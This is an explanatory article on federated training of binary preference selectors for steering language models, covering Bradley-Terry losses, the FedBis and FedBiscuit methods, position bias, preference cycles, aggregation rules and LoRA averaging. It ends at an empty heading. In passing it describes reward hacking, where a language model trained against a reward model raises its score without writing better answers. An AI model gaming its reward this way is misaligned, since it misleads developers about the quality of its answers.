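# Federated training of binary preference selectors for steering language models

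## Learning what people prefer without collecting their data

Federated training of binary preference selectors teaches a language model what people like in its answers while keeping the record of those preferences on their own devices. Suppose someone asks an assistant on their phone about a rash or a debt. The app shows two answers side by side, and the user taps the better one. That tap is useful training data for the company that runs the assistant, but it is attached to a question the user might not show to a friend.

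Companies already ask users for taps like this. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a screen on which an earlier version of ChatGPT asked him to choose between two answers. He uses it to show how noisy such data can be, because the answers were so similar in content. The data are still worth having because most people can tell which of two answers is better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. The usual alternative is to hire annotators. Lambert's example of a small contract runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000, and he lists it as an open question whether preferences that people express as paid work carry over to the product's users. Labels from AI models are cheaper, and academic work finds them about as good, but by his account the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

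Besides users' reluctance, data-protection law and limits on sharing data between jurisdictions often prevent preference data from being gathered in one place, according to *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026). A group of hospitals whose doctors rate an assistant's answers could face the same rules. In this field, a "client" is anyone or anything that holds such data and does not send it out, such as a phone or a hospital, and the "server" is the central party that coordinates the training and owns the language model.

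### Preference pairs and reward models

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it, and a label that records which answer the person preferred. The label is relative, so the preferred answer may be wrong but less wrong than the other. Some labelling screens record more detail, such as a position on an eight-point scale from strongly A to strongly B, but in the examples Lambert cites, the developers still reduced the response to a binary choice before training.

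Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the established way to use such pairs. A developer starts with a language model that can follow instructions, collects preference pairs, and fits a reward model to them, which gives a single answer a numerical score. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert illustrates the effect of this and related training with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which had been trained only to continue text, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other late-stage training, gave only his name and dates in office.

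Developers usually build a reward model by adding one small layer to a language model, so that it outputs a number where it would otherwise predict the next word. People supply choices, though, and no numbers, so the scores need a link to the choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, provides it. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

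$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to every score does not change the probabilities, since the formula uses only the differences between scores. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

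A single score per answer also forces all answers to a prompt into one order, and real preferences do not always fit one. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. No three scores can reproduce that cycle. A binary selector is not limited this way, because it takes the prompt and both answers together and outputs only A or B.

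The reward model only approximates human judgement, so reward hacking can occur: a language model trained heavily against the reward model raises its score without writing better answers. RLHF commonly includes a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point, which limits reward hacking but doesn't remove its cause.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model on preference pairs with a classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the probabilities the starting model gives them.

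### Training where the data are

RLHF and DPO in their ordinary form assume that the developer has the pairs on its own machines. Federated learning sends the model to the data instead. Its basic procedure, federated averaging, runs in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these clients trains its copy on its own data for a number of steps.
3. Each client returns the changed model and keeps the data.
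4. The server averages the returned models, weighting them by a fixed rule, and the result is the starting point for the next round.

Training for several steps on each client before each upload can reduce the number of communication rounds. If each client sent just one small correction per round, it would do little computation each time, but training would take a very large number of rounds. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), which introduced federated averaging, cites an image model that took 50,000 training steps on a standard collection of handwritten digits. Contacting thousands of phones that many times would be impractical. Under federated averaging, a client with $n$ examples that goes through them $E$ times in batches of $B$ takes $En/B$ steps between one download and one upload. With 320 preference pairs, batches of 32 and three passes,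 the client takes 30 steps per exchange with the server.

Exchanging a full language model with seven billion parameters, at two bytes each, means sending 14 gigabytes in each direction. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of that traffic. It freezes the original weights and adds to a weight matrix $W$ a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the model computes with $W + BA$ and training changes only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 (the width of the thin matrices), the correction has 65,536 parameters, 1/256 as many as the 16.8 million in the original. Clients receive the frozen model once and afterwards exchange only these small matrices, called the LoRA adapter. *Federated Agent Optimization* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026), a survey and framework for training AI agents across organisations, puts the upload for rank-8 adapters at about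 76 megabytes per round, which is easy over a home connection but still noticeable on a mobile plan.

### When clients disagree

Averaging works best when all the clients' data would train the model toward roughly the same behavior. But users' preferences often differ, which is called preference heterogeneity. For example, a user who wants three lines and a user who wants every caveat would choose opposite answers from the same pair.

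The standard federated objective has no place for them. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) writes it as a sum over $K$ clients of the average Bradley-Terry loss on each client's data $\mathcal{D}_k$, with one shared reward function for everybody:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\big[-\log p_\theta(\text{label} \mid \text{pair})\big]$$

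The paper's complaint is that this averages out conflicting preferences, for instance between users who put helpfulness first and users who put harmlessness first. A small calculation makes the complaint concrete. Suppose a share $q$ of equally weighted clients prefers the first answer of some pair and the rest prefer the second. The loss on that pair is then

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the shared model gives to the first answer, and the minimum lies at $p=q$. With a 70/30 split the best shared model outputs 70%. Ask it for a plain choice and it picks the first answer every time, which is wrong for three clients in ten. With an even split it outputs 50% and has learned nothing about the pair, although every single client may have a firm and consistent opinion.

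This holds for a binary selector just as it does for a reward model, since both learn to predict one probability per pair. It also appears in experiments. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* compares training methods on clients that fall into opposing groups of equal size. A single model trained with federated averaging does no better than random guessing on these clients, at least until it is trained for a few more steps on a client's own data. The even split is the worst case, and the result doesn't show how much real users disagree in this way.

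### The system in one pass

Clients collect preference pairs in ordinary use. They train a shared binary selector by federated averaging, with a loss that penalises the wrong letter, until it predicts the choices of people across the whole group. The server then has its language model write two or more answers to each of its own prompts and uses the selector to label the preferred answer in every pair. It trains the language model on these artificially labelled pairs with DPO.

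Each client keeps its prompts, answers and labels private. It sends the server only its update to the selector, usually an adapter, plus a few loss values in the version that trains several selectors. The language model being improved can stay on the server. The server doesn't need the clients' prompts because it uses its own. However, the selector must generalize from the clients' questions and answers to the server's, and much of the system's quality depends on how well it does so.

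Yang and colleagues note that model updates can reveal information about the examples behind them, so a system that keeps data local still needs further protection before it can be called private. When a phone assistant runs in the company's data centre, the company has already received the question and written both answers, so keeping data local protects only the user's choice between them. The full benefit goes to users whose assistant runs on the device and to organisations that run their own.

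Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the design in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*. They first posted the paper in July 2024 as *On the Client Preference of LLM Fine-tuning in Federated Learning*, and it appeared under the new title at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They divided public collections of human preferences among simulated clients, without using real phones, and describe the result as the first benchmark for federated RLHF.

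Wu and colleagues set out to solve two problems, one of which was the amount of computation required of clients. The obvious way to federate RLHF is to have every client train the full language model, for example with DPO on its own preference pairs, and then average the results. That is a lot of computation for a phone. A selector is also a language model, but it only has to choose between answers that another model has written, and it can be far smaller than that model. In their experiments, a selector with half a billion parameters labelled the answers of a language model with seven billion. The server does the computationally heavy work of generating answers and training on them.

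The other problem was disagreement between clients. Their simpler method, FedBis, still has this problem because it trains one selector for everybody. FedBiscuit groups clients with similar preferences, trains one selector per group, and has the selectors vote on each pair of answers that the server's model generates. Wu and colleagues also present the use of several selectors as a defence against reward hacking.

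## The selector: a model that chooses between two answers

A binary selector starts as an ordinary small language model. Wu and colleagues used Qwen-2-0.5B, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters. The last layer of such a model normally produces a number, called a logit, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next. The researchers cut this layer down to two outputs, "A" and "B", and the selector chooses the one with the higher logit.

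The selector's input is a filled-in template. For question answering, the template contains an instruction, the user's query, the two answers under the headings "Response A" and "Response B", and the words "Your choice", in that order. For summaries, a forum post replaces the query. The selector processes the input as one sequence, so it can compare a sentence in answer B with the matching sentence in answer A, which a reward model can't do.

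The designers wrote part of the preference into the instruction. For question answering, the instruction is to choose a helpful response that is "precise, concise, and casual", and for summaries it is to choose the more precise and concise of the two. Every client trains with the same wording, including a user who likes long, formal answers. Training can override the instruction, because the loss depends only on the labels. In the question-answering data, those labels come from the number of likes each answer got on Reddit, which may have little to do with concision. The wording probably matters most early in training and on prompts unlike the clients' own. Wu and colleagues don't report a run with a neutral instruction, so it is unclear how much of the selector's preferences comes from the clients.

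### The loss, and why each pair goes in twice

With only two outputs, the probability of "A" depends on the difference between the logits $z_A$ and $z_B$:

$$p(A)=\frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A}+e^{z_B}}=\sigma(z_A-z_B)$$

The loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(\text{correct letter})$. Client $m$ minimises its average over the local dataset $\mathcal{D}_m$, where $\phi$ stands for the selector's weights and $i$ for the label (0 for A, 1 for B):

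$$F_m(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_0,y_1,i)\sim\mathcal{D}_m}\big[\ell_{CE}(i\mid\phi;x,y_0,y_1)\big]$$

This loss looks like the Bradley-Terry loss with $z_A-z_B$ in place of the difference between two scores, except that each logit depends on both answers and their order.

If a client always put the preferred answer first, a selector could get every pair right by always choosing A. Wu and colleagues therefore have the client store each pair twice, once as (prompt, preferred, rejected) with label A and once as (prompt, rejected, preferred) with label B.

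Take a user who asked how to get red wine out of a shirt and preferred a three-line answer to a full page. Early in training, the selector might produce these numbers:

- With the short answer first, A leads by 1.0. The correct letter, A, has a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31.
- With the long answer first, A leads by 0.4. The correct letter is now B, which has a probability of 40%, and the loss is 0.91.

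The selector picked the first answer in both orders. Let $c$ be its preference for the short answer and $b$ its preference for the first position. The first answer's lead is $c+b=1.0$ when the short answer comes first and $-c+b=0.4$ when it comes second, so $c=0.3$ and $b=0.7$. Without $b$, the loss would be 0.55 in both orders, which is below the current average of 0.61, so training pushes $b$ towards zero. If the client had stored only the version with the short answer first, removing $b$ would have raised the loss from 0.31 to 0.55, and training would have kept the position bias.

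Other developers shuffle the two answers in each pair and store the pair once. That balances the two positions over a large dataset, but not on a client with very little data, such as the smallest client in Wu and colleagues' summarization experiment, which has a single pair. Storing both orders balances every pair exactly but doubles the number of training examples.

### Is a selector cheaper to train than a reward model?

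Wu and colleagues claim that a selector takes much less computation to train than a reward model. Training must store the intermediate results of a forward pass, called its computation graph, until the backward pass has computed how to adjust the weights. The Bradley-Terry loss needs the scores of both answers, so a reward model stores two graphs per pair. A selector stores only one, though it covers a longer sequence.

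Suppose the prompt has $P$ tokens and each answer has $R$. For sequences of a few hundred tokens, memory for the graph and computation both grow roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. A reward model then handles $2(P+R)$ tokens per pair and a selector $P+2R$, so the selector saves one reading of the prompt. Over both orders the selector handles $2P+4R$, which is always $2R$ more than the reward model. Two made-up cases show how much depends on the task:

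| Tokens per pair | Reward model | Selector, one order | Selector, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: 400-token post, 50-token summaries | 900 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Questions: 50-token query, 200-token answers | 500 | 450 | 900 |

A client can process the two orders one after the other, so the single-order column is the relevant one for memory. The selector needs 44% less memory for its graph in the summary case but only 10% less in the question case, where the template adds around 70 tokens of instructions and headings that offset much of the smaller saving. The weights take the same space either way, about one gigabyte for half a billion parameters at two bytes each.

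Which model needs less computation depends on what is held fixed. If both go through the same pairs once, the reward model needs less, by 10% in the summary case and by 44% in the question case. Wu and colleagues instead fix the number of steps. Each client takes 30 steps per round with 32 examples per step, or 960 examples. A reward model with the same settings would process 960 pairs, so the selector needs less computation, but its 960 examples cover only 480 pairs, each in both orders. It would take an experiment to show which model reaches a given accuracy with less computation. A developer could also shuffle the pairs and store each one once, in which case the selector would process fewer tokens per pair than the reward model, not counting the instruction.

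The reward model's second graph is also avoidable. Both of its sequences begin with the same prompt, so an implementation can process the prompt once and hold $P+2R$ tokens, the same as the selector. Alternatively, it can score the first answer without keeping a graph, run the second answer and compute its corrections, and then rerun the first. This takes one extra forward pass but holds at most $P+R$ tokens at a time, fewer than the selector needs.

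Wu and colleagues report neither memory use nor training time for a selector or a reward model, so their claim of "significantly less computation" depends on the argument about graphs. That argument supports a memory saving when prompts are long and answers are short, but it doesn't establish a saving in computation.

### Comparing more than two answers

A trained reward model scores $n$ answers in $n$ runs. A selector needs $n(n-1)/2$ runs to compare every pair, or twice that if it sees each pair in both orders. Wu and colleagues' server generates two or four answers per prompt, which requires one or six comparisons, while sixteen answers would require 120.

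A selector can pick the best of several answers without comparing every pair. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) used a knockout tournament, which finds a winner among eight summaries in seven comparisons. *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) tested two ways to choose among 11 answers from different language models. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 110 runs. A single pass, which compares the best answer so far with the next one, takes only ten comparisons but gave worse results.

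Developers who need to rank many answers have often preferred scores for this reason. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained both a pairwise model and a reward model, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst answers for DPO. They did so because scoring takes less computation and because they could easily subtract a length penalty from a score to counter a bias towards long answers. *Think Before You Score* (2026), on image generation, likewise uses scores for reinforcement learning over large groups of outputs and keeps pairwise comparisons for training the reward model. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on training conversational characters in production, uses both kinds of model, each built from Llama 3.1 70B. The scores guide the reinforcement learning, and both models then evaluate the result, which makes it harder for the language model to get a good evaluation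 by exploiting one of them.

### Do pairwise models judge better?

Jiang and colleagues argue that a model should take two answers as input together because good answers often differ only slightly. When answers are short, a few words can determine which one is more helpful or more harmful, and training a model to score answers one at a time doesn't require it to detect that difference.

Two experiments with centrally collected data support them, though not equally well. Zhao and colleagues trained models with 11 billion parameters on 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. The pairwise model, which outputs A or B as a selector does, agreed with people on 73.2% of held-out pairs, and the scoring model on 71.3%. But they trained the scoring model to label each summary "Good" or "Bad" separately, so a good summary counted as bad whenever it had lost to a better one. Part of the gap may come from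 this labeling, which a Bradley-Terry reward model doesn't use.

Dong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a pairwise model and a Bradley-Terry reward model from the same eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, on the same data. They tested both on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with a known better answer. The table gives the accuracy of both in percent, along with that of the original Llama-3 model when they prompted it to judge.

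| RewardBench category | Prompted only | Reward model | Pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 99.4 | 98.3 |
| Chat Hard | 44.3 | 65.1 | 65.8 |
| Safety | 71.3 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| Reasoning | 73.5 | 86.4 | 94.7 |

The only large difference between the two trained models is in reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. Perhaps a wrong step is easier to find when a different solution is shown alongside. On ordinary chat, which is closer to what a phone assistant's users would label, the two models are about equal.

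It is less clear how far these results carry over to a selector with half a billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues found that smaller versions of both their models did not train reliably. But Dong and colleagues cite a project in which PairRM, Jiang and colleagues' pairwise model with only 0.4 billion parameters, supplied useful labels for training a much larger language model.

### When the order changes the answer

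A selector's choice can change when the two answers swap places, whereas a reward model gives an answer the same score in either position. Training on both orders reduces this position bias but may not remove it. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the selector can use answer A when it processes answer B, but not the reverse. Wu and colleagues write that storing both orders "eliminates the position effects", which is true of the balance of labels in the training data. However, *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes pairwise models as still highly asymmetric after training on shuffled pairs, though it gives no figure.

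Accuracy averaged over both orders can hide position bias. As *Think Before You Score* points out, a pair on which the selector changes its answer when the order is swapped always contributes 50%, since one of the two choices must be right. A selector with 80% accuracy might be right in both orders on 80% of pairs and wrong in both on the rest, or it might be right in both orders on 60% and choose by position on the other 40%.

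*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), also about judging images, measures position bias as the accuracy in the original order minus the accuracy after swapping. That works if the better output is usually in the same position. If it comes first in half of the test pairs, a model that always picks the first output scores 50% both times, and the measured bias is zero. A safer measure is the share of pairs on which the model picks a different output after swapping. Wu and colleagues don't report it for their selectors.

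Position bias matters here because the server labels each pair in one order only. In the wine-stain example, the label would go to whichever answer came first. Since the server's language model writes both answers in the same way, their order is effectively random, so the bias adds noise to the labels without favouring any one style. Running both orders and averaging the results would remove much of that noise. The short answer led by 1.0 in one order and trailed by 0.4 in the other, so its average lead, with the effect of position removed, is 0.3. Only the server would have to do the extra work.

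### Cycles, as errors and as preferences

Separate comparisons can also form a cycle, such as preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. Recent measurements come from large language models that were prompted to act as judges, not trained as selectors. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found cycles in 10.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two public collections of answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 2.0% for one set of GPT-4o's judgements. For comparison, a judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

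It would be natural to treat every cycle as a mistake, and a cycle does make shortcuts unreliable, because the winner of a tournament then depends on the draw. But the *Judgment Distribution* paper also found that judges who reasoned step by step before choosing were more accurate and produced more cycles. And a group of people can have cyclic preferences even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Imagine three equally weighted clients who rank a short, a detailed and a reassuring answer to a question about a rash:

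- Client 1: short, detailed, reassuring
- Client 2: detailed, reassuring, short
- Client 3: reassuring, short, detailed

Two of the three prefer short to detailed, two prefer detailed to reassuring, and two prefer reassuring to short. A selector can learn all three majorities and give each a probability of 67%, for an average loss of 0.64. A reward model can't, because the three score differences around the cycle must add up to zero. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score, which means a probability of 50% for every pair and a loss of 0.69, the same as guessing. This difference is relevant to federated training in particular, because a model that aggregates many people's choices has to deal with patterns like this.

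However, the benefit may not reach the language model. DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, so it can't satisfy three labels that form a cycle, and training on them moves the language model in directions that largely cancel out. No cycle can arise when each prompt has only two answers. It is also unclear how common real cycles are in people's preferences about answers.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proposes a way to represent cycles without position bias or running the language model on every pair. Its general preference model turns each answer separately into a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer $y_i$ gets an angle $\theta_i$, and the lead of $y_i$ over $y_j$ is $\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)$. Three answers spaced 120 degrees apart each beat the next by 0.87, which corresponds to a probability of 70%. Swapping two answers exactly reverses the sign of the lead, and $n$ answers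 need only $n$ runs of the language model. However, the model never reads two answers side by side, and its training needs two sequences per pair, as a reward model's does.

On cyclic datasets that the researchers built for the purpose, the general preference model reached 100% accuracy, while Bradley-Terry reward models reached between 50.0% and 62.9%. On RewardBench, which wasn't designed around cycles, the general preference model raised the average from 74.9% to 82.3% at two billion parameters and from 90.6% to 91.9% at eight billion. Both gains are for the best of four settings for the length of the list. The researchers also used the two-billion-parameter versions to train a language model. After three iterations of their own training method, the language model's win rate was 48.3% with the general preference model and 44.2% with the reward model. But the answers had also become longer,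 and after a correction for length the reward model was ahead, 42.2% to 37.7%.

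## Training one selector across many clients

FedBis, Wu and colleagues' method, trains one selector for all clients by federated averaging, using client datasets that stay fixed throughout training. In each round, the server draws $A$ of the $M$ clients uniformly at random without replacement and sends them the current selector $\phi_r$. Each selected client takes $K$ training steps on its own copy. At every step, client $m$ draws a batch from its dataset, computes the gradient of its loss $F_m$ on that batch, and changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla F_m(\phi)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It then returns its selector, $\phi^m_{r,K}$, and the server combines the returned selectors into $\phi_{r+1}$.

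The purpose of all this is to minimise a weighted sum of the clients' losses:

$$F(\phi)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m F_m(\phi),\qquad \sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m=1$$

The weights $p_m$ determine how much each client's preferences count. If they are proportional to the amount of data, every pair counts equally, so in the summarization benchmark a client with 12,985 pairs has 12,985 times the influence of a client with one. Setting every $p_m$ to $1/M$ instead gives every client equal influence. Wu and colleagues require only that the weights sum to one and don't state which ones they used. *Revisiting Weighted Aggregation in Federated Learning with Neural Networks* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes weighting by data as the usual choice in federated learning, but *FedAWA* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) warns that relying on dataset size alone often makes training unstable.

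### The averaging rule

In the rule that Wu and colleagues print, the server multiplies each returned selector by a number $w_m$ and adds up the results:

$$\phi_{r+1}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{A}}w_m\,\phi^m_{r,K},\qquad w_m=\frac{M}{A}\,p_m$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of sampled clients. The factor $M/A$ makes up for the clients that the server didn't draw. If all clients are weighted equally, each returned selector gets a weight of $1/A$ and the rule is an ordinary average.

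When clients are weighted in proportion to their data, the weights used in a round sum to 1 only on average over many rounds. The summarization benchmark has 92,858 pairs on 53 clients, and the server draws five clients per round. The largest client holds 14.0% of the pairs, so whenever the server draws it, its selector alone gets a weight of $\frac{53}{5}\times 0.140=1.48$. In a round with five small clients, the weights may total 0.2. Given the spread of client sizes in this benchmark, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.56. The standard deviation is about 0.20 for question answering, where the server draws ten of 200 clients per round and the clients hold more similar amounts of data.

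Wu and colleagues justify the rule by its agreement with the objective "in mathematical expectation", but deviations from the expected value can still compound over hundreds of rounds. Suppose local training leaves one of the selector's weights unchanged on every client. Each round still multiplies that weight by the round's total. If the totals alternate between 1.5 and 0.5, they average 1, but the weight shrinks by a quarter every two rounds and is almost zero after 500 rounds.

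This wouldn't change the original language model, because clients train and return only a LoRA adapter. But the adapter's correction is a product of two matrices, and the rule rescales both, so a total of 0.5 cuts the correction to a quarter. Local training couldn't reverse this reduction. Wu and colleagues use AdamW, an optimiser that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so 30 steps at their rate of 0.00001 would move each weight by only about 0.0003.

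Since their selectors improved the language models, they probably didn't run this rule with weights proportional to data. They may have used equal weights, or their program may divide by the total. The pseudocode for the first phase of FedBiscuit also suggests that the printed formulas don't exactly match the program, because it omits $p_m$ from the rule, which would give five returned selectors a total weight of 53. The *LLM* documentation for FederatedScope, the framework they built on, doesn't give the averaging weights either.

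Two changes make the rule safe for unequal weights. The server can normalise, that is, divide by the sum of the $p_m$ of the clients it drew, so that the weights always add up to one. Or it can average the changes that clients made and add the result to the old selector:

$$\phi_{r+1}=\phi_r+\sum_{m\in\mathcal{A}}w_m\big(\phi^m_{r,K}-\phi_r\big)$$

Now a weight that no client changes keeps its value, whatever the total. FedBiscuit's main phase uses a version of this without the factor $M/A$.

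A single weight, currently 2.00, can show how the rules differ. The largest client returns 2.02. Four other clients each return 1.99, and each has 1,536 pairs, the average for the rest of the benchmark.

| Rule | New value |
|---|---|
| As printed, weights proportional to data | 4.390 |
| Normalised, weights proportional to data | 2.010 |
| Average of changes, with $M/A$ | 2.023 |
| Average of changes, without $M/A$ (FedBiscuit) | 2.002 |
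| Equal weights | 1.996 |

Equal weights move the selector in the opposite direction from the rest, because four clients then outvote one.

Each repair has a drawback. Under normalisation, the largest client supplies about 68% of the average when it takes part, but it takes part in only 5 rounds out of 53, so its influence over the whole training is roughly 6%, well below its 14% share of the data. Averaging the changes with $M/A$ keeps the influence at 14% but multiplies the client's change by about 1.5. FedBiscuit's version never enlarges a client's change, but it is slow because five equally weighted clients out of 53 move the selector only 9.4% of the way to their average. The pseudocode lists a global learning rate, which could speed this up, but the printed averaging rules don't contain one.

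Li and colleagues found that a total below one shrinks the model's weights, much as weight decay does (a standard technique that pulls weights towards zero), and can help the model generalise. They optimise the amount of shrinkage, whereas under the printed rule it depends on which clients the server happens to draw.

### What 500 rounds amount to

Wu and colleagues train for 500 rounds, with 30 local steps per client and round, 32 examples per step and a LoRA rank of 8. For summaries that makes

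$$500\times 5\times 30\times 32=2{,}400{,}000$$

examples, or about 13 passes over the 185,716 examples that result from storing each pair twice. For question answering it is 4.8 million examples and about nine passes.

The number of passes over the data varies widely around these averages, because every client does the same number of steps however much data it has. In the summary task, the server draws each client about 47 times, and a client with plenty of data processes some 45,000 examples. The largest client makes fewer than two passes over its data. The client with a single pair has two examples, one per order, and processes both at every step, about 1,400 times in total. Its copy of the selector can learn little from them beyond those two answers to that one post. In the question-answering task, where the smallest client has 260 pairs, the range is narrower, from about 3 passes to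 about 46.

Sampling ten clients per round for 500 rounds creates 5,000 training slots. In a real deployment with a million users, almost all of those slots would go to different people, each of whom would train once, and more than 99% of users would never take part. The selector would be trained on far more varied data than in the benchmark, but training would rarely return to a client to correct what later rounds had undone.

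### Client drift

During the 30 local steps, each client fits its copy of the selector only to its own pairs, so the copies move apart, an effect called client drift. Drift would be a problem even if one selector could serve every client well, because the average of several local optima is generally not the optimum of the average loss.

A selector with a single weight $w$ is enough to show it. Suppose client 1 has the loss $2(w-1)^2$ and client 2 the loss $\tfrac12(w+1)^2$. Client 1 would like $w=1$ and client 2 would like $w=-1$, but client 1's loss rises four times as steeply when it doesn't get its way, so the average loss is lowest at $w=0.6$. Both clients train with a learning rate of 0.01, and the server averages the results with equal weights until $w$ no longer changes from round to round:

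| Local steps per round | Final $w$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.46 |
| Very many | 0.00 |

With one step per round, the server averages two gradients taken at the same point, which is the same as training on the average loss. With very many steps, each client reaches its own optimum every round, and the server averages 1 and −1. This average doesn't reflect client 1's stronger preference, because a finished model contains no information about how steep the loss around it was.

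More rounds with fewer local steps in each would reduce the drift but require more communication. A lower learning rate also helps, and the one Wu and colleagues chose keeps the copies close together within a round. They name drift as a limitation of FedBis and expect it to lengthen training, but they don't vary the number of local steps, so the size of the effect on a selector is unknown.

The selector also shifts between rounds because the server samples only a few clients at a time. If one round's clients ask about cooking and the next round's ask about law, the selector moves towards the first group and then towards the second. Averaging more clients per round would reduce these shifts, but not the effect of the local steps.

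### Averaging a product

A LoRA adapter represents the correction to a weight matrix as a product $BA$. The straightforward way to average adapters, called FedIT, is to average the clients' $B$ matrices and $A$ matrices separately. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) points out that the model computes with the product, and multiplying the averaged $B$ by the averaged $A$ does not give the average of the clients' products.

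If both matrices are single numbers, client 1 might return $B=1$ and $A=3$, while client 2 returns $B=3$ and $A=1$. Each client's correction is the product $BA=3$. The server averages $B$ and $A$ separately to get $B=2$ and $A=2$, so its correction is 4 instead of 3.

For two equally weighted clients, the error is

$$\frac{B_1A_1+B_2A_2}{2}-\bar B\bar A=\frac{(B_1-B_2)(A_1-A_2)}{4}$$

so it vanishes if the clients agree on either of the two matrices and grows with their disagreement on both. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) likewise describes an error that increases as clients become more different.

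In FedBis the error may well be small. All sampled clients start the round from the same adapter, so if 30 steps move each entry by at most about 0.0003, two clients can end up at most 0.0006 apart. Plausible values early in training are $A=0.02$ and $B=0.001$. If two clients start a round from these values and move both entries by the full 0.0003 in opposite directions, the error is less than half a percent of the correction. A higher learning rate would quickly increase the error, which grows with the square of the distance between clients.

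The simplest remedy is to let only one matrix differ between clients. *Improving LoRA in Privacy-preserving Federated Learning* (2024) introduced FFA-LoRA, which initializes $A$ randomly, freezes it, and trains only $B$. Because all clients share the same $A$, averaging the $B$ matrices averages the products exactly, and clients upload about half as much. Wu and colleagues cite this paper for the LoRA training of one of their comparison methods, but they cite only ordinary LoRA for the selectors.

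Freezing $A$ limits what the adapter can learn, because the correction responds to the layer's input only through the rows of $A$. At rank 8, these are eight directions in an input of perhaps a thousand numbers, chosen at random before training. *Rethinking LoRA for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning in Large Models* (2026) proves that if the best correction needs any other direction, FFA-LoRA stays a fixed distance away from it, no matter how long it trains. RoLoRA avoids this by training $B$ in one round and $A$ in the next, so both matrices are trained but only one differs between clients at a time. LA-LoRA, the method proposed in *Rethinking LoRA*, alternates between the two matrices within each client's local training. This also removes the restriction, but both matrices then differ between clients at the end of the round, and averaging them separately can bring the error back.

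Tests with privacy noise also give evidence against freezing $A$. Clients or the server add this noise so that the result reveals little about any one contributor. In *Federated LoRA with Sparse Communication* (2024), ordinary LoRA and a sparse version that halved communication were both more accurate than FFA-LoRA. *Differentially Private Federated Low Rank Adaptation Beyond Fixed-Matrix* (2025) presents FedASK, which updates both matrices under such noise. It reports improvements over earlier methods of up to 11.5% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with a seven-billion-parameter model, and up to 46% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a 13-billion-parameter model. Those are the best cases under strong noise, which FedBis doesn't use, and neither paper trains a preference selector.

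The server can also compute the average of the products directly. FedEx-LoRA averages $A$ and $B$ separately, then adds the leftover error to the frozen weights so that the sum is exact. This changes the frozen weights, so a client last sampled ten rounds ago has to download the changes it missed. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier* describes another method, FLoRA, as stacking the clients' matrices, which reproduces the sum of their products, and then compressing the result to a low rank. The sum of five rank-8 corrections can have a rank as high as 40, so compressing it back to rank 8 may lose information.

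Both approaches require the server to receive each client's two matrices separately. That conflicts with secure aggregation, recommended by Wu and colleagues, which reveals only the combined result to the server. FFA-LoRA and RoLoRA are compatible with it because they need only sums. RoLoRA looks like the most sensible precaution for FedBis, with its low learning rate, but someone would first have to measure whether the averaging error reduces a selector's accuracy at all.

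### What a client's device has to do

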